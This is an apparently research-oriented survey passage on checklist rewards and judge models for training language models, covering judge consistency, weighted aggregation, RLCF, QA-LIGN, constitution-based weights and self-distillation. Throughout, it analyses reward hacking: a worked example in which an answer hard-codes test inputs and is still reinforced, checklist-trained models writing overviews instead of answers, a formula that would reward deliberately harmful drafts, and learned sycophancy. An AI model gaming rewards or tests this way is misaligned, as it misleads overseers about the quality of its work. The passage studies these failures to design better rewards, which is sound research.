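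A more forgiving rule also helps. Allowing one failed check would have raised the share of correct security reports that the generated list passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. But if every item counts equally, meeting the easy ones can give an unsafe answer a good score. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a test in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for patient safety.

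To find the checks that cause errors, Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. When an answer must pass every check, the checks that fail it share the credit or blame equally. For example, two checks that fail a flawed answer each get half a point of credit, while a check that alone fails a correct answer gets a full point of blame. The method needs only one label per answer, indicating whether it should have passed.

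Asking a model to review the lists for gaps and vague wording made them worse. One handwritten list passed 97% of correct reports, but after the model added requirements such as advice on fixing the problems, it passed only 6%. Across the experiments, these reviews deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had wrongly failed a correct report.

### One rule at a time or the whole list

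A judge can assess all the items in one call or each item in a separate call. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that this choice changes the verdicts. In one of their examples, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The answer says that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, but doesn't encourage the user to contact a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given the rule among many others.

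The researchers tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using 57 rules from a simplified version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In one setting, the judge received all the rules, gave a verdict on each and then gave an overall verdict on whether the answer had broken any. In the other, it received one rule per call. The researchers repeated every call five times to allow for random variation.

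The violation rate differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model. Judges almost always found fewer violations when they saw the full set. Many of the largest differences were on style rules, such as being concise or warm. But the judges were also more lenient on rules that OpenAI places at the highest level of authority, including one about acting within an agreed scope of autonomy.

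Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on the full set of rules differs from what its verdicts on the separate rules imply. For example, a judge that finds a violation when shown one rule alone should also find that the answer violates the full set. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and on 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Their overall verdict nearly always followed from the rule verdicts they gave in the same call, so the inconsistency came from interpreting individual rules differently when other rules were present, rather than from combining verdicts badly.

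These results don't show which verdicts were right. Mistakes in the separate calls could account for some of the growth with the size of the set. If a judge wrongly found a violation in 1% of separate calls, and the errors were independent, 57 calls would produce at least one false violation in 44% of conversations. Such errors wouldn't explain why verdicts on individual rules become more lenient in a larger set, but they could make checking rules separately too strict, as the ten checks on RAGTruth were.

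Some rules may have no clear right answer. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, judge models applied 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution to 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. For 20 of the rules, the judges disagreed in more than half the scenarios.

Liao and colleagues tried three remedies for inconsistency. One required the judge to give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict. This reduced inconsistency for three of the six models but increased it for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

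Training worked better. The researchers used GRPO to train Gemma-4-31B, rewarding overall verdicts that matched the ones implied by its original separate verdicts. On new conversations, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, so it hadn't just become more lenient on each rule to make the two match. This method treats the separate verdicts as the better standard, but Liao and colleagues say that training the separate verdicts to match the overall ones would be equally valid.

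The third remedy, RuleForge, rewrites the rules without changing the judge. One model removes ambiguity from the rules, while another looks for cases on which a panel of judges would still disagree. The two best rewritten sets made Gemma's verdicts consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations where they had been inconsistent, and made them inconsistent on 4.0% where they had been consistent. Both sets added rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. An exception can remove a conflict by weakening a rule, so the researchers recommend that people check the rewritten rules before using them.

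### Judges that write their own principles

Most of the judges in these experiments were general-purpose models given a list. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, instead trained a judge to write its own principles for each question. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they first tested whether writing principles helps models that haven't been trained to do it. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was 76.1% accurate without principles and 75.9% with its own, while Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0%. Neither model benefited on a second test, which covered instruction following.

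The researchers then kept only principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict. With these, GPT-4o reached 77.8% on the chat comparisons and Gemma reached 68.0%. They needed the correct answers to choose the principles, so a judge couldn't do this on new questions. Their training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, aims to teach the judge to write useful principles without such help:

1. The judge reads a question and the candidate answers. It writes principles that suit them, criticises the answers against those principles and scores each answer from 1 to 10.
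2. The researchers collect many of these judgements and discard those that reach the wrong verdict. They also discard questions on which every attempt was right, because these are too easy. For hard questions, they sometimes tell the judge which answer is best. They fine-tune the judge on what remains.
3. They continue training with GRPO. When there are several answers, a judgement earns a reward of 1 if the best one gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise.
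4. When the judge is in use, it writes several independent sets of principles and critiques for the same question. The researchers add up the scores. They can also use a second model to predict which judgements are correct, and count only the more promising half.

Suppose three judgements score two answers 7 and 6, 5 and 8, and 9 and 6. The totals are 21 and 20, so the first answer wins. Adding up the scores reduces the influence of any one poor set of principles.

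The reward in step 3 depends only on the final scores, so the judge can be rewarded for odd or irrelevant principles if the right answer scores highest. The judge also sees the answers before writing its principles, so it could choose ones that favour the answer it already rates higher.

Liu and colleagues tested the judge on four benchmarks for reward models. All the systems in this table except GPT-4o start from Gemma-2-27B.

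| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Judge trained by an older method | 67.8 |
| Reward model that gives only a number | 68.6 |
| Judge trained by the new method, without principles | 67.5 |
| Judge trained by the new method, with principles | 69.9 |
| The same, total of 32 judgements | 71.0 |
| The same, with the second model choosing among the 32 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 |

Writing principles added 2.4 points, and the extra judgements added as much as 2.9 more but took about 32 times as much computation. On one benchmark, where answers are objectively right or wrong, the ordinary reward model did better, scoring 66.7 against 59.8 for a single judgement with principles and 63.2 for the best combination of 32 judgements. Principles helped the judge assess answers more broadly, but didn't make up for its difficulty in telling whether an answer was correct.

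### Judges that follow a stated principle

A developer may want to choose the principle instead of leaving it to the judge. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to rank a group of answers by a given principle, such as "prefer concise language without jargon". They wrote 200 principles and kept 50 for testing. On these, the 8-billion-parameter judge put 81.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 71.3% for the model it started from and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. Four large models produced the rankings that counted as correct, and people checked them.

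A version of the judge trained and tested without principles scored only 67.4%. The correct order in this test depends on the principle, so a judge that isn't given the principle is bound to do badly. The comparison shows that the judge uses the principle, but it doesn't show that principles make judgements more accurate in general.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, made a fairer comparison. They had a model turn people's written comments on answers into principles, each with a yes or no verdict. A complaint that some code lacked comments, for example, became "includes inline comments: no". They kept only principles that three annotators had raised in similar words, which left about 33,000 verdicts on 1,414 different principles. They then trained a reward model to predict the verdict from the prompt, the answer and the principle. The reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus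 that of "no".

Wang and colleagues compared a reward model that uses principles with an ordinary one trained on preferences between similar answers to the same prompts. The model with principles scored 83.6 on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and the ordinary one scored 78.5. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers, the model with principles scored 76.3 and the ordinary one 68.9. Wang and colleagues also corrected the published RM-Bench score for RewardAnything from 86.4 to 83.1, because its developers had averaged the results incorrectly.

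The difference was largest on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a judge has to prefer a correct, concise answer to a wrong one that is more detailed and better formatted. The reward model with principles scored 80.5 there, compared with 64.2 for the ordinary one. On the easy part, the model with principles did slightly worse, with 85.5 against 89.2. This supports the idea that a narrow question leaves less room for style to sway the judge.

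Some of the improvement came from the researchers' choice of principle for each type of test question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question, the score fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. Most of the advantage on RM-Bench remained, but on JudgeBench it shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0.

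## How is a checklist turned into a training reward?

A judge that uses a checklist returns one verdict per item, but the usual training methods can't use a set of verdicts directly. GRPO needs a single number for each answer, and methods that learn from preferences need a label showing which of two answers is better. Developers therefore have to choose a rule for combining the verdicts.

### The weighted sum

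The standard rule is a normalised weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define it as

r(x, y) = [w₁c₁(x, y) + … + wₖcₖ(x, y)] / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and k is the number of items. The term c₁(x, y) is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets the first item and 0 if it doesn't, and w₁ is that item's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards can be compared between prompts with long and short lists. If the list has only one item, such as "the tests pass", the formula gives the pass-or-fail reward that developers already use in mathematics and programming.

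With equal weights, both answers to the leap-year bug score 4/5. Gunjal and colleagues instead weight each item by its label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. Pitfall items are worded so that an answer meets them by avoiding a mistake. The table applies these weights to the five items, with labels chosen for illustration.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
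|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tests pass | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2. The test files are unchanged | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3. No inputs are special-cased | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4. The report says what was not done | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5. The change stays within the task | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Reward | | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The weights break the tie in favour of the honest fix, but training can still reinforce the cheat. Suppose the other two answers in the group, C and D, meet only items 2 and 5 and score 0.33. GRPO then gives A an advantage of +0.68, B +1.27, and C and D −0.98 each, so the update makes A's hard-coded line more likely, though less strongly than B's fix.

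*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem "compensation", because an answer that misses a critical item can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Some developers limit compensation by grouping items and giving an answer credit for a group only if it meets every item in it.

Many lists also contain items with negative weights, which describe faults the answer should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds the negative weight to the score if the answer has the fault, divides the score by the sum of the positive weights, and sets any negative result to 0. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for avoiding the fault and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. If a list has four items worth 1 and one worth −1, an answer that meets none of the four but avoids the fault scores 0 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

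This difference usually disappears in GRPO. Before the cut-off at 0, a score under the second rule is a fixed multiple of the score under the first, plus a constant. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean, and the multiple when it divides by the standard deviation. The two rules lead to different updates only if an answer's penalties exceed its credits, because the first rule then gives it 0 no matter how large the excess is.

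However the items are weighted, the training method receives one number. Shan and Shao note that an aggregation rule could also return a vector of scores, but most of the methods they survey train the policy with GRPO, PPO or preference pairs. The item verdicts affect the update only through the reward. Training on the separate verdicts or on written feedback needs a different kind of method.

### Checklists that produce preference pairs

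Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF) turns checklist scores into preferences. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, using 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A model writes a separate checklist for each instruction.

The simplest way to write a checklist is to ask a model to extract requirements from the instruction, but the list may just repeat the instruction in pieces. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore first had four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer each instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then read these answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and rated the importance of each item from 0 to 100. In a blind check of 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the lists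 based on sample answers 56% of the time and the directly extracted ones 38% of the time.

The rest of the method has four steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each instruction.
2. The 72-billion-parameter model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on each item. It does this 25 times, and the researchers take the average. If a program can check the item exactly, such as whether the answer contains three commas, its result counts as 0 or 100 and the researchers average it with the judge's score.
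3. The researchers calculate a weighted average over the items. They keep only the 40% of pairs in which the two answers differ most on at least one item.
4. The answer with the higher total becomes the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one. The policy then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

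DPO uses even less information than GRPO, because the pair records which answer won but not by how much. The filter in step 3 uses the scores on single items, while the label in step 4 depends on the total. The two leap-year answers would probably pass the filter, since they differ completely on item 3. But with equal weights their totals would be almost the same, so small variations in the judge's scores could make the cheating answer the chosen one.

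Scoring answers with both a judge and a program protects against some errors. In one example, the user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One answer is a good translation, and the other is a garbled mix of Spanish, English and Chinese. The program gave both answers 100, and so did the same judge model when it had no checklist. With the checklist, the judge gave the good translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

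The first version of RLCF showed signs of reward hacking. Models trained to complete the checklist sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can touch on every item without doing what the user asked. Viswanathan and colleagues then added a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum importance of 100. The answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and its tone must suit the context. This general principle addresses a fault that no individual instruction would cover.

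The researchers compared RLCF with training on preferences from two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three benchmarks in the table test whether a model follows explicit requirements, and the last two test general conversation.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist | RLCF |
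|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all requirements met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

RLCF was the only method that improved every score. The most informative comparison is with the baseline that used the same judge, number of samples and training method but no checklist. Adding the checklist produced a better policy on all five benchmarks.

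But the title's claim about reward models is too broad. Skywork did slightly better than RLCF on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Checklists had their clearest advantage on benchmarks that count how many stated requirements an answer meets, which is close to what the training rewarded. RLCF also improved a base model with no instruction training, but it didn't clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations. The base model's average on IFEval rose from 38.7 to 46.2 with RLCF and to 43.1 with fine-tuning, but the share of FollowBench answers meeting all requirements rose from 38.8% to 51.7% with RLCF and to 55.8% with fine-tuning.

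A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its value in training. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, the checklist method scored 88.5 on reasoning and 71.4 on safety, while Skywork scored 98.1 and 93.0. But training on Skywork's preferences made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench. Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF isn't a substitute for safety training.

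Scoring the answers also took a lot of compute, about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Using five judge scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept most of the benefit, but made gains on FollowBench less consistent.

### Adding up the items or asking for a total

Gunjal and colleagues used the checklist reward during reinforcement learning, with a judge scoring new answers from the policy throughout training. Their datasets contain about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 checklist items per question. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the items with access to a reference answer. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, generated 16 answers per question, GPT-4o mini scored them, and GRPO updated the policy.

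They compared two kinds of aggregation. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each item separately, and the reward is the weighted sum of those decisions. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the items and their labels, then gives the whole answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1.

One of their medical questions shows how the explicit method can go wrong. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The list has two essential items (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and a pitfall, and their weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other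 item scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives the right dose but leaves out the worked calculation and an optional remark also scores 0.81.

In implicit aggregation, a judge reads the whole list before rating the answer, so it can treat a dangerous dose as decisive. This method did best overall in the experiments, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as sometimes brittle. The result fits the finding by Asgari and colleagues that a judge given good checks as a paragraph can do as well as one that decides each check separately. Gunjal and colleagues also point out that the explicit method is easier to interpret and control. The implicit method's reward doesn't show which items an answer failed.

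The policy trained with implicit aggregation scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings without a checklist. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria. A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. All the checklist results in this table come from implicit aggregation.

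| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |

The checklist written with a reference answer improved on the plain rating by 12 points. But showing the judge a reference answer without a checklist gained 7.8 points, so the checklist seems to have added only about 4. The checklist written without a reference answer did no better than showing the judge the reference answer alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from the expert knowledge in the reference answers.

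In the main comparison, GPT-4o mini judged both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain could reflect that judge's scoring biases. The researchers also tested the science policy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions where such biases matter much less. The relative improvement there was at most 7%.

The weights made little difference. On the same 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 37.2% with the full lists, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 37.2% without the pitfalls. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are bad at predicting which mistakes other models will make, so the pitfalls they write are too vague.

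### Weights that change with the answers

An item's influence on the reward can differ from its assigned weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines judges that give each item a graded score. Suppose a judge gives 90 to answers that meet the first item and 10 to those that don't, but gives 60 and 40 for the second item. Both sets of scores correctly separate good answers from bad ones. If the items have equal weights, though, meeting the first raises the total four times as much as meeting the second. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this problem, but they don't record how close an answer came to meeting an item.

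*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights of checklist items according to the answers being compared. Its method, discriminative variance weighting (DIVA), gives more weight to items that separate better answers from worse ones within a pool of candidates, so that trivial or redundant items don't dilute the reward.

In GRPO, an item that every answer in the group meets has no effect anyway, because it raises all the scores equally. DIVA can still change the relative weights of items on which the answers differ. A simple version would weight each yes-or-no item by its variance, p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that meet it. If two of four answers pass the tests, item 1 gets a weight of 0.25. If only one answer special-cases the inputs, item 3 gets 0.19. This weighting suits items that measure ordinary quality, but it could reduce the penalty for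 a serious fault just because it is rare.

With DIVA, Qwen3-8B improved its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8%, more than with reward models that score the whole answer or with earlier checklist methods. This is some evidence that better aggregation can help with general conversation too, because AlpacaEval compares whole answers and Skywork had clearly beaten RLCF on an AlpacaEval test.

### Gates, minimum scores and a safety cap

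OpenAI had trained models on rewards built from separate rules before most of this research. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues had a model judge whether short statements about an answer were true, for example that a refusal was judgemental. They fitted weights to these judgements and added the weighted sum, which dealt with safety, to the helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model.

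*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that limit how far good qualities can make up for bad ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini helped write its fixed list of 167 questions, which are grouped under three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and 40 narrower dimensions. Forty-two of the questions are yes-or-no "gates" that check for hard violations, and the rest ask for a grade from A to F. The judge skips questions that don't apply.

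The reward for one answer takes three steps:

1. If an answer fails any gate in a dimension, the whole dimension scores −1. Otherwise the dimension takes its lowest grade, where A counts as 1, B as 0.5, C as 0.1, D as −0.5 and F as −1.
2. The average over a principle's dimensions gives the three scores s_help, s_honest and s_harmless.
3. The reward is R = min(s_harmless, (s_help + s_honest + s_harmless)/3).

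Grades of A, A and C give a dimension a score of 0.1, whereas averaging them would give 0.7. The last step is the safety cap. If an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and 0.1 for harmlessness, the average is 0.6, but the cap lowers the reward to 0.1.

Dineen and colleagues say that a single safety violation caps the total reward, but the averaging in step 2 weakens this cap. If ten harmlessness dimensions apply and an answer fails a gate in one but gets top marks in the others, s_harmless is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and the answer can still earn a reward of 0.8. A true veto would also require taking the minimum over the dimensions.

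The policy writes a draft, reflects on it and writes a revision, and the judge scores both versions. If R₁ is the draft's reward and R₂ the revision's, GRPO receives

- R₁ + R₂ + 10(R₂ − R₁) if the revision is better
- R₁ + R₂ − (R₁ − R₂) if it isn't

The second expression simplifies to 2R₂, so the draft doesn't affect the reward. The first simplifies to 11R₂ − 9R₁, which unintentionally rewards worse drafts. A revision worth 0.6 earns 2.1 if the draft was worth 0.5, and 11.1 if the draft was worth −0.5. The policy could increase its reward by deliberately writing a harmful draft and then repairing it. Reflect-Reasoning's penalty for bad drafts guards against this exploit.

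Dineen and colleagues found that harmful content persisted in the drafts. They attributed this to the short training run of 100 updates and expected longer training to improve the drafts. The formula gives reason to doubt that longer training would help, although their results don't show that the policy was deliberately making its drafts worse.

They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and trained it on 1,600 such requests. For comparison, they trained the same starting model with DPO, using answers from Meta's safety-trained model as the preferred answers.

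| Measure | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps | QA-LIGN, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, six safety benchmarks | 34.9% | 18.4% | 18.7% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench attacks | 67.3% | 43.0% | 51.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 4.8% | 6.5% | 0.7% |

QA-LIGN matched the longer DPO run on the six benchmarks and refused far fewer harmless requests, but it resisted the HarmBench attacks less well. Counting training steps also makes QA-LIGN look more efficient than it is, because one update needs 167 × 5 × 16 = 13,360 calls to the judge by the researchers' own formula, while DPO needs none. The comparison changes both the training method and the source of feedback, so it doesn't show whether the gates and minimums work better than a plain weighted sum. Testing that would require a run with the same questions and judge but with a weighted sum instead.

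### A constitution with adjustable weights

QA-LIGN's developers chose its scoring rules by hand. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) instead estimate weights from a model's preferences, then deliberately change some of those weights. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's 2026 constitution into 329 scored items, about 60% of which concern helpfulness or avoiding harm.

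Each item must measure a single behaviour, and a higher score must always mean more of it. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback are therefore separate items. If they were opposite ends of one scale, increasing that item's weight would favour one extreme over the other.

A judge can't detect some behaviours from a single answer. If a model praises a poem that the user likes, the praise may be sincere, or it may be sycophancy (telling the user what they want to hear). For checklist items about such behaviours, the judge also sees answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and checks whether the model's assessment changes.

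The researchers used the 89 items that varied most in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate answers on these items and ranked the same answers using the constitution. The researchers then fitted a linear model to find the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. The reward is again a weighted sum, but the weights can be negative.

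To change a model's behaviour, the researchers altered one or two weights and left the others fixed. They picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tuned the model on those answers. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, measured the results:

- **Political lean.** Increasing the weight on conservative arguments and reducing the weight on liberal ones by the same amount moved all three models' answers in a conservative direction. The shift also appeared on political topics that the researchers had left out of training.
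- **Helpfulness.** A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful, but also more harmful. The test prompts were ones where the more helpful answer was the less safe one, so some trade-off was likely.
- **Sycophancy.** A larger penalty reduced the gap between a model's ratings of the same text when the user liked it and when the user disliked it. This carried over to kinds of text that weren't in the training data.

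Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but changing the helpfulness weight shifted political lean somewhat, making some models more liberal. Scores for general knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, although some fine-tuned models scored below the originals.

The sycophancy result also shows why visible weights are useful. Gemma had ranked the answers using a constitution that discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Training on that reward would have encouraged sycophancy. An ordinary reward model could contain the same bias without anyone noticing, but here the researchers could see the weight and reverse it. Constraining the weights to be zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones gave similar results.

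A checklist can also keep a bias in the preference labels out of the reward if none of its items express that bias. Gaebler and colleagues added increasing amounts of gender bias to preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policy, but the checklist reward changed little. Its discrimination item measures whether a model treats men and women differently, not which jobs it recommends to each, so the checklist's weights couldn't easily represent a preference for stereotypes.

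These experiments test the reward less severely than reinforcement learning would, because the models learned from the best answers in a fixed pool instead of repeatedly writing new ones to raise their score. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether the weights would work as predictably under reinforcement learning, or whether policies would learn to hack the reward. Any behaviour missing from the list also remains uncontrolled.

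### When the policy is its own judge

In several of these methods, the judge is the policy or a copy of it. QA-LIGN's judge is the model the policy starts from, and it stays fixed during training. Dineen and colleagues chose it partly because safety-trained models often refuse to assess harmful text. Gaebler and colleagues have each model score and rank the answers it will later train on. Self-grading doesn't require a stronger model, but the judge may overlook the same problems as the policy.

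One solution is to give the judge information that the policy doesn't have. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel and colleagues trained models to write research plans. A model read published papers and extracted a research goal and a list of what a good plan should include. The policy saw only the goal, while a frozen copy of the original model graded the plan against the list. Checking whether a plan includes a particular control experiment is easier than thinking of that experiment, so a judge no more capable than the policy can provide useful feedback.

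Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a judge that changes during training. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), explains that the model compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and the results provide the reward for tasks such as creative writing. Some criteria describe general qualities, including clarity and relevance. Others forbid particular tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. The developers keep updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that its judgements are based partly on verified results. They warn that the criteria may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is uncertain.

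A higher self-assigned score is weak evidence of improvement, so the gains need to be confirmed with a judge that wasn't used in training. QA-LIGN used Llama Guard 3 to count unsafe answers and GPT-4o mini to count refusals, so the improvement in safety didn't depend on the training judge. GPT-5.6 Luna also detected the behavioural changes that Gaebler and colleagues produced.

In Goel and colleagues' study, human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of machine learning goals, and approved 84% of the extracted criteria. Grading by a panel of leading models also showed relative improvements of 12% to 22% across machine learning, medicine and recent preprints. The evidence for Kimi K2 is weaker because Moonshot combined self-grading with many other kinds of training, and the finished model's benchmark scores don't separate their effects.

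These outside checks show that self-grading can produce real improvements, but comparing the trained model with the original doesn't measure how much a better judge would have added. In the experiments on Reflect-Reasoning, the policy trained with its own original model as judge did somewhat less well than the one trained with a stronger judge.

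## What does structured feedback carry that a single score loses?

A checklist reward ends up as one number per answer, whoever does the judging. The five yes-or-no verdicts on the leap-year bug checklist can form 2⁵ = 32 patterns, so they carry at most 5 bits of information. Their equal-weight sum has only six possible values, from no items met to all five, so it carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. If all 32 patterns were equally likely, the sum would carry 2.20 bits, because most patterns give a total near the middle. A score of 0.8 fits five different patterns, one for each item that could have failed, and a score of 0.6 fits ten.

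Unequal weights, such as 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, would give every pattern of verdicts its own total, so anyone who knew the weights could work out the verdicts from the score. This wouldn't help the policy, though. Separate verdicts are useful only if the training method can use them, and GRPO uses the score only to decide how strongly to reinforce or discourage the whole answer.

### Finding the part that failed

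Credit assignment means working out which parts of an answer raised or lowered its score. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it can single out the hard-coded line in answer A only over many groups of answers, and only if answers with that line score lower on average. The policy also has to write a better answer now and then.

Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* that a small slip in a long derivation earns the same reward of zero as complete nonsense. Groups with identical scores give GRPO no training signal, and they are common. They made up 62.9% of the groups in *RISED*, where Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on three kinds of task at once.

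A process reward model can locate the fault in an answer by scoring each step, but training one usually requires labels for individual steps. Written feedback that names the failed item and the offending line also locates the fault. Test programs and model judges can produce this feedback easily, but it is hard to turn a sentence into a parameter update.

### Self-distillation from feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do this with a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It relies on the fact that a model often does better at a task once it has read what went wrong. The same model has two roles. As the student it sees only the prompt, and as the teacher it also sees the feedback. Each round of training has four steps:

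1. The student writes an answer.
2. The environment, for example a program that runs tests, returns feedback on the answer as text.
3. The teacher reads the prompt and the feedback, then goes through the student's answer. At each position, it gives a probability for every possible next token. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

After training, the model has to answer without any feedback. The quantity that training minimises is

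L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad[π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_<t is the part of the answer before position t, and f is the feedback. π_θ(· | …) stands for the model's probabilities for the next token, given the text after the bar. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) log[p(i)/q(i)], which is zero when p and q match and grows as they differ more. "Stopgrad" means that the update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets. Without stopgrad, training could also reduce the divergence by making the teacher's probabilities depend less on the feedback.

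Suppose the student is about to write the hard-coded line in the leap-year function, and the feedback mentions the stored value for 2024. The probabilities at that position might be as follows (the numbers are made up).

| What the next token begins | Student | Teacher | log(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special case for 2020 and 2024 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |
| The general leap-year rule | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.98 |
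| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The divergence at this position is 0.78. The last column plays the same role as the advantage in GRPO, but has a separate value for each possible token at each position. The update makes the special case less likely and the general rule more likely, even though the student never generated the general rule. Nothing changes at positions where the teacher's probabilities match the student's.

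SDPO takes only slightly longer than GRPO, because calculating probabilities for an existing answer is much faster than writing a new one. But when the teacher's parameters changed in step with the student's, training eventually broke down, and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start, and about 50% with one that followed the student slowly.

### What SDPO gained

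The main experiment used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. During training, the feedback came from half of each problem's tests and included details such as an error message and the input that caused it. On the full set of tests, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% accuracy. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers.

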